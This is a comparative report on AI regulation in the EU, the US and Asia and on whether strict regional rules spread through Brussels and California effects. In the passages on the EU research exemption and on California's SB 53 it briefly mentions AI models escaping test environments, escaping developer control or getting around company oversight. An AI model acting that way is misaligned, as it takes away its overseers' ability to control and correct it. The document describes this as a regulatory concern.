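# Regulatory divergence among the European Union, the United States and Asia and its effect on AI safety

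## The rules for AI developers in the European Union, the United States and Asia

Regulatory divergence is the difference between jurisdictions in what the law requires of the same activity and in how far the authorities enforce it. The difference is large for artificial intelligence. The European Union applies one broad statute, the AI Act of 2024, to any developer that sells there. The United States has no federal AI statute and relies on presidential orders, a voluntary accord and a few state laws. Asian governments' approaches range from China's compulsory registration of chatbots to Singapore's voluntary guides. Many of these rules apply to the same few companies, because a developer in San Francisco usually sells the same model in Paris, Seoul and Tokyo.

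Researchers disagree about how regulatory divergence affects AI safety, meaning the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. Some expect the strictest rules to spread around the world. Others expect development to move to wherever the rules are weakest, or governments to loosen their rules one after another for fear of losing business. Still others think regional rules matter less than is commonly claimed. All these views depend on assumptions about what the laws require, and the details can be surprising. The top fine for breaking a rule on powerful models is about 20,000 US dollars in South Korea and 3 per cent of worldwide turnover in the EU. Two of the three American state laws on such models have not yet taken effect.

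### The European Union

The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) treats AI systems and AI models separately. A system is a finished product, such as a tool that sorts job applications. A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can do many kinds of task, and companies build it into many products.

The Act sorts AI systems into four tiers of risk, which *What are the emerging regulations to rein in AI harms?* (Chee, 2026) describes with examples. Spam filters and AI in video games are minimal risk and have no specific duties. Chatbots are limited risk, so the company must tell people they are talking to a machine, and generated content needs a label. High-risk systems are those used in sensitive areas such as hiring, credit and medical devices. They must keep activity logs and meet a high standard of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act bans uses in the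 top tier, such as systems that manipulate people.

The high-risk tier is the one most companies worried about. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation of July 2026, postponed its main duties until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI inside regulated products (Lewis Silkin, 2026). National authorities will do most of the enforcement for AI systems. The Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (AGORA, 2024), sets fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for banned practices, and up to €15 million or 3 per cent for breaches of the high-risk duties.

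The separate chapter on general-purpose models matters more for the safety of the most capable models. It requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation for the regulator, give usable information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source developers are exempt from some of the paperwork. These requirements have little to do with preventing catastrophes.

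The heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risk from the most capable models, whether to public health, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Because nobody can measure that directly before a model exists, the Act uses computing power as a stand-in. Under Article 51, which the Dresden consultancy DATUREX reprints, the law presumes that a model has the relevant capabilities once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ floating point operations (single additions or multiplications, roughly). A common rule of thumb for estimating the figure is

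training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters therefore crosses the line after about 17 trillion tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, had 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.8 × 10²⁵, nearly four times the threshold. The threshold is only a presumption. A developer can argue that its model lacks the capabilities in question, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can designate a model that falls below the line or move the line itself.

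A developer whose model is above the threshold must notify the Commission, test the model (including by attacking it as an adversary would), assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026), the developer must give notice when it knows it is developing such a model, which may be well before launch. Most of the relevant companies have signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that sets out how to meet these duties. The Act does not require a licence, so a developer that has given notice and done its assessments can release the model without waiting for a reply.

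The EU AI Act can apply to companies based outside the EU, which lawyers call extraterritorial scope. Article 2 covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based, as well as foreign providers and users of AI systems when someone uses the output in the EU. The only sure way for a developer to avoid the Act is to stay out of the European market.

Article 2 also exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. The exemption is meant to let researchers experiment without paperwork, but it matters for safety because a developer of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) may run a new model in-house for months before selling it. Some of the dangers that worry safety researchers most, such as a model breaking out of its test environment, can arise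 during those months. The wording does not settle how much of that period the Act's duties cover. The Act also exempts models that exist only for scientific research, and AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

The duties for models began on 2 August 2025. For the first year the Commission could talk to companies but not punish them. Since 2 August 2026 its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, has had five formal powers, listed by the law firm Wilson Sonsini: it may request information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require measures to reduce risk, in serious cases request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and impose fines. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* adds that the access can extend to source code, and ranks these powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed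 over frontier AI. Refusing to answer a request for information is enough to incur a fine, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage therefore sets the maximum for any developer with a turnover above €500 million, and at a turnover of €20 billion it comes to €600 million. However, the European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues", which are private talks with the company, as its first tool of choice.

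AI companies also face European laws other than the AI Act. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs personal data in training sets, and in August 2026 ChatGPT became the first chatbot on the EU's list of large online services that face extra scrutiny under its content rules, according to eNCA's *US, China, EU* (2026), an AFP comparison.

### The United States

Congress has passed no general AI law. Agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission apply older statutes to AI companies where relevant. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the most powerful systems to share safety test results with the government, but President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. The federal government now asks frontier developers only for voluntary measures.

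The main instrument is Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave agencies 60 days to build a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking, and the director of the National Security Agency decides at what level a model becomes a "covered frontier model". A developer may then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. Those partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, get access before the public does, so the many summaries that describe this as 30 days before public release are slightly inaccurate. The order also states that none of this authorises compulsory licences or permits.

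The scheme can do only so much for safety more generally, because its threshold concerns only cyber capabilities. A model that was unusually helpful to someone building a biological weapon would not qualify on that ground. The scheme is also limited because outsiders cannot check the procedure. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported in August that the White House had decided not to publish the framework. As a result, only the companies that may choose to take part know the details.

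A second voluntary scheme followed on 29 September 2026, when the heads or founders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, together with OpenAI's president, signed an accord with Trump at the White House. Its formal name is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies promised internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, an independent outside auditor to check that the controls work, and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but there is no penalty for breaking it. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, noted that the companies were already doing some of these things or had promised them before. The text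 leaves open the possibility of turning the steps into law later.

Binding rules on frontier models come from the states, and California moved first. Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it has applied since January 2026. New York and Illinois largely adopted its definitions. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. This threshold is ten times the European one, and Llama 3.1 405B is well above the European threshold but well below California's. A "large frontier developer" is a company that trains such models and, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

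A large frontier developer must write and publish a safety framework that sets out which dangers it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. No later than the day it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The law covers "catastrophic risk", which is much narrower than the EU's systemic risk. It means the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's control.

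The company mostly decides what its framework contains. SB 53 lists ten topics that the framework must address, such as cybersecurity and the use of outside assessors, but sets no level of danger at which a developer has to stop. A company violates the law if it fails to comply with its own framework or makes a false statement about its compliance. A developer can reduce its risk of a violation by promising little, but it has to do so in public.

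SB 53 explicitly covers the period that the European exemption leaves uncertain. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries, every three months by default, of catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. Frontier developers of any size must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who work on these risks from retaliation if they report them.

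Only the state's Attorney General can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. That is a small sum for a company with tens of billions in revenue, and the embarrassment of a public lawsuit is probably the larger deterrent. The penalty also applies only to *large* frontier developers. A smaller company that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a basic report and notify the state of incidents, but it faces no civil penalty under the statute if it doesn't.

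New York's RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act), which Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It follows the same design as California's law but is stricter in some respects. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a June 2026 comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum, finds that the two laws define a frontier model the same way, but New York sets a reporting deadline of 72 hours where California allows 15 days. The comparison also lists penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations and a requirement that large developers keep their ownership filings with the state up to date.

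On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the third state to enact a frontier AI safety law. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act keeps the $500 million revenue threshold and has the same 72-hour deadline as New York's law, or 24 hours where life is at risk (Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). It also requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance, which no other state does (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million after that, and again only the Attorney General can bring a case (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

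According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law's disclosure filings and whistleblower protection start on 1 January 2027, and its safety framework and audits start on 1 January 2028. The firm calls the three state laws together a de facto national standard. That may well prove right, but in early December 2026 only California's law is in operation. Congress could also preempt all three, meaning override state law on the same matter, but has so far declined to do so.

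### Asia

Asian countries regulate AI in different ways. China has more binding rules than any other country in the region and checks services before launch. South Korea and Vietnam have passed general AI statutes that partly resemble the EU's, Japan has a statute without penalties, and Singapore and India rely mainly on guidance.

China regulates AI through several narrow regulations rather than a single law. Most come from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The central one is the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since 15 August 2023. It applies to services for the public in mainland China and exempts research that the public cannot use. Providers must use training data from lawful sources, get consent to use personal information, and prevent the service from producing prohibited content, which ranges from pornography and ethnic hatred to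 anything that endangers national security.

Services that regulators think could shape public opinion or mobilise people must register with the authorities before their public launch. In practice, this includes the big chatbots. The requirement is the closest that any of these jurisdictions comes to licensing. The check is largely about content. In a 2024 technical document, the national cybersecurity standards committee tells companies to assemble at least 2,000 test questions and to show that at least 90 per cent of a sample of the answers are acceptable. None of these measures depends on computing power.

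A later regulation has required labels on AI-generated text, images, audio and video since 1 September 2025, some visible to the user and some hidden in the file's data. Another, covering companion bots (chatbots that play the part of a friend or partner), took effect in July 2026. According to Chee, its rules require breaks to prevent addiction, reminders that the bot is not a person, age checks and time limits for minors, and they ban intimate virtual relationships with minors. The rules also forbid digital clones of real people without their consent, eNCA reports.

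China's generative AI measures refer to older laws for penalties. The heaviest fines come under the Personal Information Protection Law, at up to 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5 per cent of the previous year's turnover. Where no older law applies, the regulator can issue warnings, order corrections and suspend the service. Suspension probably matters most to a company whose income depends on staying online. The regulator can also have a foreign service blocked for breaking the rules, but OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in mainland China, so these rules mostly bind Chinese developers.

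South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force on 22 January 2026. It resembles the EU's AI Act in outline, with duties for "high-impact" AI in areas such as health care and hiring, and duties to tell users about generative AI and label its output. Developers of the largest models must also identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and set up a system for handling incidents. The implementing decree sets the threshold for these requirements at 10²⁶ operations, the same figure as California's, and adds conditions about how advanced the model is and how much harm it could do. Foreign companies above a certain size must appoint a representative in the country.

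South Korea's sanctions are mild. The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won, or around $20,000, and the Ministry of Science and ICT promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any. South Korea is therefore similar to the EU in having AI legislation, but closer to Japan in how lightly it penalizes violations.

Japan's act to promote the research, development and use of AI has applied in full since 1 September 2025. It set up a strategy headquarters under the prime minister and includes a request that companies cooperate with government policy. The government may look into cases where AI has harmed people's rights and give advice, but the act contains no fines.

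Vietnam's National Assembly passed an AI law in December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. Providers must classify each system as high, medium or low risk before putting it into use. High-risk systems need a conformity assessment, the kind of check against technical requirements that the EU uses for products. Systems that were already running have 12 months to comply, or 18 in health care, education and finance. The law lets the government set the amount of the fines. The law regulates uses, much as the EU's tiers do, and has no computing threshold for frontier models.

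Singapore has chosen to guide companies through voluntary frameworks. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority has published several, including one for generative AI in 2024, and offers software for testing AI systems against common principles. Rules for particular sectors, such as finance, also apply to AI.

India has no AI statute either, as Morgan Lewis' *The New Rules of AI* (2025) confirms. The government's voluntary AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 set out principles and argue that existing laws can deal with most harms. However, since February 2026 India's rules for online platforms have required labels on synthetic images, audio and video.

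### The rules side by side

The table gives the position in early December 2026. For the EU it shows only the rules on general-purpose models.

| Law or scheme | Whom it binds | Size of model | Before release | Enforcer | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act | Anyone selling a general-purpose model in the EU | Extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | Documentation; above the threshold also notice, testing and risk reduction | European Commission (AI Office) | €15m or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
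| US: June order and September accord | Volunteers | Classified cyber threshold (order) | Up to 30 days of government access, by choice | None | None |
| California: SB 53 | Frontier developers; most duties only above $500m revenue | 10²⁶ | Safety framework; transparency report by release day | Attorney General | $1m per violation |
| New York: RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much as in California | 10²⁶ | Much as in California | Attorney General | $1m, then $3m |
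| Illinois (from January 2027, in part 2028) | Much as in California | 10²⁶ | Much as in California, plus a yearly outside audit | Attorney General | $1m, then $3m |
| China | Services for the public in mainland China | No threshold | Registration, for services that can shape opinion | Cyberspace Administration | Suspension; fines under older laws |
| South Korea: AI Basic Act | Companies serving the Korean market | Safety duties from 10²⁶ | Risk assessment; notices and labels | Ministry of Science and ICT | 30m won (about $20,000) |
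| Japan | Companies in general, as a duty to cooperate | No threshold | Nothing specific | None | None |
| Vietnam | Providers and users of AI systems in Vietnam | No threshold; risk classes | Classification; assessment if high-risk | Ministry of Science and Technology | Left to government decree |
| Singapore and India: guidance | Volunteers | No threshold | Nothing compulsory | None | None |

Which jurisdiction is strictest depends on the type of rule. The EU has by far the highest fines. China has the strictest requirements before launch, and Illinois will have the strictest on outside audits once that part of its law takes effect. California is the most explicit about models that a company uses only internally.

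### Regulatory culture

A popular explanation for why these governments differ so much is regulatory culture, the shared beliefs about markets, government and rights that shape what lawmakers in a place regard as normal. The best-known version appears in *Digital Empires* (2023) by Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, which describes three models of governing the digital economy. In the American model, which is market-driven, lawmakers trust companies to innovate, put a high value on free speech and think government intervention needs special justification. In the Chinese model, which is state-driven, technology serves economic growth, social stability and the political control of the Communist Party. The European model is rights-driven. It is based on the fundamental rights of individuals and the health of democracy, and the state is expected to protect both against powerful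 companies.

The official texts often match what Bradford's scheme would predict. In the Federal Register, the American president declares that "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, refer to human-centric AI and a high level of protection for fundamental rights, even though the regulation postpones duties. China requires registration only for chatbots that might mobilise society.

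The content of the rules fits the three models less well. China's limits on companion bots protect children from emotional dependency, and in September 2026 the European Commission proposed that chatbots must not create emotional dependency in children, in wording, quoted by eNCA, that would fit in the Chinese regulation. California, where much of the market-driven industry is based, has a binding law on catastrophic risk, and the EU delayed its high-risk rules after European companies complained that they would fall behind. South Korea and Vietnam, whose statutes combine European categories with industrial policy, don't obviously fit any of the models. Bradford means the models as broad tendencies and accepts that they overlap. They help explain which arguments will be well received in Washington, Beijing or Brussels, but they are much less useful for predicting what a particular law will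 contain.

One part of the cultural story, the belief that Europeans are cautious about new risks and Americans are relaxed about them, was properly tested long before the current AI laws. Earlier writers had mostly argued from a few famous disputes, such as those over genetically modified food and hormones in beef, where Europe was plainly stricter. These were a biased sample, because disputes become famous when the two sides disagree. *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States* (2005), by James Hammitt, Jonathan Wiener and three co-authors, instead compiled a list of almost 3,000 risks to health, safety and the environment, drew 100 of them at random, and coded whether European or American regulation was more stringent in each year from 1970 to 2004.

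Averaged over the 100 risks, they found no significant difference in strictness between Europe and the United States over the period. They found some evidence that Europe became modestly stricter relative to the United States from about 1990. For individual risks, the most common pattern was no change in who was stricter. A later book that Wiener and Hammitt edited with two colleagues, *The Reality of Precaution* (2011), adds case studies with similar results. For instance, the United States was more precautionary about fine-particle air pollution and about the risk of donated blood carrying the human form of mad cow disease.

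The data stop in 2004 and mostly cover risks such as chemicals, accidents and diseases, so they can't be used to predict how either side would treat a general-purpose technology that a handful of American companies dominate. The shift since 1990 may also have gone further after 2004. But the study does undermine explanations of the AI Act that rely on a European temperament. If Europeans were more cautious by nature, the sample should show greater European caution across most risks and most years, and it doesn't.

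## The view that strict regional rules spread worldwide

A strict rule can change what companies do far outside the region that adopted it. A company that sells the same product in many countries may find it cheaper to follow the strictest rule everywhere than to make a separate version for each market. If most AI developers do this, regulatory divergence matters less than a comparison of the laws would suggest, because users in lenient countries get the strict version too.

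### From California to Brussels

The political scientist David Vogel argued in *Trading Up* (1995) that free trade often strengthens national standards for health, safety and the environment, contrary to the common belief that it always weakens them. His best-known example was car exhaust standards, on which California has led the other American states since the early 1970s. No large carmaker wants to lose the Californian market, and designing a car is expensive, so a manufacturer that has developed a cleaner car for California has good reason to sell it in other states too. Vogel called this the California effect. The term now covers any case in which companies active in several jurisdictions adopt the strictest standard in all of them.

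It is less clear how far the effect reaches beyond cars. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, examined what pollution control cost in each American state from 1977 to 1994 and found "at best a minor role for California". Their measure covers pollution control in general, much of it presumably at factories. A factory in Ohio doesn't have to follow Californian rules, whereas a car sold in Los Angeles does, so the finding doesn't refute Vogel. It suggests that the effect depends heavily on what a rule regulates. The essays in *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, a 2004 volume that Vogel edited with Robert Kagan, offer mixed evidence, since standards tended to become stricter but continued to differ between countries.

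Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, argued that the EU had come to play California's role for the whole world economy, without needing treaties or the cooperation of other governments. Companies would often prefer another rule, she argued, but giving up European customers would cost them more than complying. In her account, the EU wanted common rules for its own single market, and its influence abroad was largely a by-product. The common rules tended to be strict because it was often easier to raise the laxer members' standards than to lower those of the stricter members.

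*Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014), a shorter version of the argument, distinguishes two forms of the Brussels effect. It is de facto when companies follow EU rules where no law requires it, and de jure when other governments adopt similar laws. Bradford expects the de facto effect to lead to the de jure one, because an exporter that has already paid to meet EU standards has a reason to lobby for the same standards at home, where its purely domestic competitors have avoided the expense. But she also thinks the de jure effect often doesn't follow. American law on competition, privacy and food safety stayed different while much of global business followed European rules.

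People also use the term "Brussels effect" when a law with extraterritorial scope binds foreign companies directly. Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, points out that this is different from companies extending a rule by choice. A developer in San Francisco that applies the AI Act to the model it sells in France is only obeying the law. The de facto Brussels effect begins when the developer applies the same rules for its users in Texas.

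### What has to be true for companies to follow EU rules elsewhere

*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022), written when the AI Act was still a draft, is the fullest application of this view to AI. The paper breaks the de facto effect into two decisions that a company makes when the EU adopts a strict rule: whether to stay in the European market and, if it stays, whether to sell the compliant product everywhere or make a different one for the rest of the world. The rule spreads only if the company stays and sells one product. The paper lists five conditions that make this likely, and they mostly match the five that Bradford lists.

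The market has to be large, both in absolute terms, so that companies stay, and relative to their sales elsewhere. Bradford's example of a failure is an EU directive on scrapping old cars, which had almost no influence on American carmakers because they sold virtually no cars in the EU. It had a good deal of influence on Japanese and Korean carmakers, which sold many there. For AI, Siegmann and Anderljung estimate the EU's share of the world market at no less than 15 per cent, or at 20 or 22 per cent by other methods. They add that the companies have to be international. EU rules on chemicals spread widely, but its rules on metals did not, because most metal companies sell only in their own region. It also helps if the companies are few and large, since they can then more easily settle on the same policy, and none of them loses out to a competitor. Frontier AI fits this description very well,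 unlike credit scoring and software for border guards, which the Act treats as high-risk.

The EU's rule also has to be stricter than other countries' rules in at least one respect. Bradford notes that when two governments are each stricter on different points, a company that can't separate its markets may end up following a combination that is stricter than either law. Frontier AI could now be such a case, because the AI Act goes further than California on most risks, while California goes further on models that a company uses only internally. A company can combine the rules this way only if they are compatible. Siegmann and Anderljung worried about a clause in the draft Act directing developers to consider where people would use a high-risk system. If regulators read it as requiring European training data, companies would have to build a separate system for Europe, which would keep the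 rule from spreading.

Regulatory capacity means having the expertise to write workable rules and the staff and powers to enforce them. A company that can safely ignore a rule in Europe has no reason to follow it elsewhere. Siegmann and Anderljung's 2022 assessment of this capacity was mixed. The draft Act required training data to be "free of errors and complete", which is close to impossible. It allowed large fines, but the Commission expected each member state to need only 1 to 25 extra staff to enforce it. As a precedent, they used the GDPR, under which regulators issued about 91 fines in the first year and 990 in total by the end of 2021. But they also cited an Irish civil liberties group's finding that 98 per cent of the major cases referred to Ireland, where several of the biggest technology companies have their European headquarters, remained unresolved.

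For a strict regional rule to spread worldwide, the people and companies under it must be unable to escape it easily. Economists call such a market inelastic. Bradford contrasts consumers with capital. If the EU taxed financial trades heavily, traders could move elsewhere, but a strict food safety rule won't make Europeans emigrate. Siegmann and Anderljung think people who use AI are also unlikely to leave, but businesses that buy it are more mobile, since a manufacturer might build its next factory somewhere else. Developers may also launch later in Europe or invest less there if the rules are expensive to follow. The Commission estimated that the draft Act would add 6 to 10 per cent to the cost of developing a high-risk system, and a study it ordered put the figure at up to 17 per cent. The spread of a rule also depends on customers outside the EU. A product that complies with EU rules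 sells better if they take compliance as a sign of quality, as buyers in Australia and New Zealand do with the CE mark on European products, but worse if compliance makes it slower or less capable.

The last condition is a high cost of product splitting, meaning that it is expensive to offer different versions, features or launch dates in different regions. Bradford distinguishes three reasons why splitting may be impractical:

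- **Legal.** Two companies can't merge in one country and stay separate in another. When the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell in 2001, the deal was dead everywhere, although the American authorities had cleared it.
- **Technical.** Google had trouble isolating its European data, so it changed its practices worldwide.
- **Economic.** Dow Chemical brought all its production into line with the EU's chemicals regulation because separate production would have cost too much.

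Bradford expects no Brussels effect where companies can cheaply treat each market differently. Film distributors have sold DVDs with regional codes, and a company can easily pay different minimum wages in different countries. She also lists car emissions, since manufacturers now use different technologies to meet different regional standards. Car emissions were Vogel's leading example of a standard that spreads, so whether a product's standards spread can evidently change over time. Bradford warns that technical obstacles to separating markets may not last, because companies that dislike a rule have a reason to invent ways around them.

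For AI, Siegmann and Anderljung restate the condition in terms of how early in production the two versions must diverge, which they call early or late "forking". If a rule affects the data or the training, the company needs two models and pays for nearly everything twice. If a rule affects only the finished product, the company can adjust it cheaply for one region. When European rules on driver assistance changed, Tesla used a software update to reduce what its Autopilot could do in Europe and left its cars elsewhere unchanged. A company can just as easily limit a notice that tells users they are talking to a chatbot to one region, because a visitor's internet address usually shows which country they are in.

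### A worked example

The second decision comes down to a short inequality. A company that stays in the EU will follow the EU rule everywhere if

*L* + *v* < *s*

where *L* is what it loses elsewhere because customers there like the compliant product less, *v* is the cost of applying the rule elsewhere, and *s* is the cost of keeping a second version, including whatever other countries' own laws require of it. The cost of complying inside the EU doesn't appear, because the company pays that either way. The formula simplifies the one in Siegmann and Anderljung, who assume that a product that meets EU rules also meets everyone else's.

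In an invented example, a company earns 30 in the EU and 100 elsewhere. Compliance in the EU costs 6, applying the rule elsewhere costs another 2, and keeping a second version costs 5. Customers elsewhere don't mind the compliant version, so *L* is zero.

| Choice | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the EU | 100 | 100 |
| Stay and keep two versions | 30 − 6 + 100 − 5 | 119 |
| Stay and comply everywhere | 30 − 6 + 100 − 2 | 122 |

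The company complies everywhere. Now suppose the rule concerns a single feature, which the company can switch on or off by country at a cost of 0.5. Two versions then bring in 30 − 6 + 100 − 0.5 = 123.5, so the company splits its product.

The decision to stay in the EU holds under a much wider range of assumptions than the decision to sell one version everywhere. Leaving would pay off only if compliance in the EU cost more than 28, nearly everything that the company earns there. But if the compliant product drove away only 4 per cent of the business elsewhere, *L* would be 4, and two versions would be the better choice. Two versions would also be better if earnings elsewhere rose to 300 and the cost of applying the rule there rose in proportion, to 6, because that would exceed the cost of a second version. A large European market can therefore make companies obey the EU's rules in Europe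 without leading them to apply those rules elsewhere.

### Which safety duties would spread

The theory predicts that some parts of AI law will spread more readily than others. Duties that concern the model itself are hard to split by region. When a developer tests whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, the result holds wherever people use that model. Similarly, protecting a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that anyone would need to run a copy, is of little use in one region if they are poorly protected in another, because a thief needs only one copy. A developer could train a second model for Europe, but few would want to because of the cost. Siegmann and Anderljung cite an estimate of $4.6 million for training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and frontier models now cost far more.

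Developers can easily vary labels on generated content, individual features and launch dates by region. The rules that users see may therefore differ a lot between regions, while the less visible work on catastrophic risk is much the same everywhere. This is better for safety than the reverse, because the most serious dangers come from the model itself.

This reasoning has some weak points. A test may reveal a danger that exists everywhere, but a developer can still address it in only one region, by filtering a model's answers, checking users' identities or having staff review suspicious accounts there. Siegmann and Anderljung note that work done by people grows with the number of users, as it does for social networks that employ thousands of content moderators, so extending it worldwide is expensive. They do see one source of pressure to fix problems everywhere, which is that a company that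 has found a fault in its European product would struggle to tell an American court that it had no reason to suspect the same fault in its American product. They add, more speculatively, that the same legal worry could lead a company to keep its regional products and risk teams separate, so that a discovery in Europe is weaker evidence of a fault elsewhere.

Staggered launches can also limit how much European rules protect users elsewhere. A developer that releases a model in the United States in March and in Europe in September may do the European assessment only after millions of people have used the model for months. A rule improves safety only if it makes companies do something they wouldn't have done anyway. Most frontier developers already tested for dangerous capabilities before the AI Act applied, so the Act did not spread that practice to them. Bradford says she is explaining why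 strict standards spread, not judging whether they are desirable, since the same mechanism would spread badly designed rules as well as good ones.

### How other governments come to adopt similar laws

Siegmann and Anderljung describe four channels for the de jure effect. Only one of them is Bradford's sequence from companies to governments.

In the blueprint channel, a government facing a problem borrows the text or approach of a law the EU has already written about it. This is most likely when the EU moves first and promotes its law abroad. China has often borrowed from EU law, for example in its rules on chemicals, competition and personal data. In Brazil, the lower house's rapporteur for an AI bill named the EU's efforts as the main inspiration.

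EU rules also spread through multilateral bodies. The EU has long had influence in the International Organization for Standardization, which writes technical standards that many countries use. Much of the language in the EU expert group's 2019 guidelines on "trustworthy AI" also went into the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Forty-two governments signed those principles. Some researchers expected more resistance to EU influence because the United States and China had begun to treat AI standards as a matter of national security.

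Bradford emphasises pressure from firms that already comply with strict rules and want other governments to adopt them, but there is surprisingly little evidence for this. Siegmann and Anderljung found only one clear European case, an environmental management scheme whose participants helped turn it into an international standard in 1996. After the GDPR, the heads of several large American technology companies called for a similar federal law, but it is hard to know how much lobbying followed. Such pressure has worked more often from California, whose environmental standards have repeatedly become federal ones. Siegmann and Anderljung therefore thought that strict AI rules would most plausibly reach the federal level through the states, with companies fighting a state law, losing, and then asking Congress to apply the same rule to everyone.

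Trade conditions are the most direct way for regional rules to spread. The GDPR lets personal data flow freely to a country if the European Commission finds that the country protects it adequately, and Japan strengthened its privacy rules before it obtained that finding. The draft AI Act offered no comparable reward, so Siegmann and Anderljung considered this channel implausible for AI.

A similar law in another country doesn't prove that EU rules spread there. Two governments may respond to the same problem in the same way independently, and the EU may not have acted first. A 2018 California law requires some bots to identify themselves, so if other countries adopt such a rule, Siegmann and Anderljung would credit California rather than the EU. They recommend checking who acted first and tracing how the idea spread.

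### The 2022 forecasts

Siegmann and Anderljung concluded that both de facto and de jure effects were likely for parts of the EU's AI rules. They gave their forecasts in words instead of percentages. This makes the forecasts harder to score, but most are specific enough to compare with events.

| Subject | Forecast in August 2022 |
|---|---|
| High-risk: medical devices, machinery and other products under existing safety law | De facto effect likely, if the Act adds new requirements |
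| High-risk: hiring and managing workers | Plausible, but the authors were unsure |
| High-risk: remote biometric identification, legal software | Perhaps, if buyers come to see EU compliance as the gold standard |
| High-risk: government uses, credit scoring, infrastructure | Unlikely, because these markets are regional |
| General-purpose models | Likely for some, depending on whether the Act covers them and whether compliance affects training |
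| Chatbot notices and content labels | Weak de facto effect, unless customers value disclosure |
| Banned uses | Mostly no effect; a small chance that the ban on manipulation changes recommendation algorithms |
| Similar laws elsewhere | Likely for parts of the Act, above all the requirements for high-risk systems; more likely in China than at federal level in the United States |
| Washington effect (American rules spreading) | Unlikely, because the United States would probably not be stricter than the EU |
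| Beijing effect (Chinese rules spreading) | Less likely than a Brussels effect; some chance through Chinese exports, or among governments that share the Communist Party's aims |

The forecast included a de facto effect for only some high-risk systems and only some requirements, such as record-keeping, risk management and cybersecurity. The Commission estimated at the time that high-risk systems made up 5 to 15 per cent of the EU's AI market. Nobody can properly check this part of the forecast yet, because the Digital Omnibus has postponed the main high-risk duties.

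General-purpose models are a better test of the theory. When the paper was published in 2022, it was unclear whether the Act would cover them. The final version does, and its heaviest duties concern work on the model itself, which the theory says companies can't easily confine to Europe. The paper's forecast about Washington concerned only federal law, and there is still no general federal AI statute. The paper explicitly left open the possibility that California would set rules that others would follow.

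## The view that strict rules push AI development elsewhere

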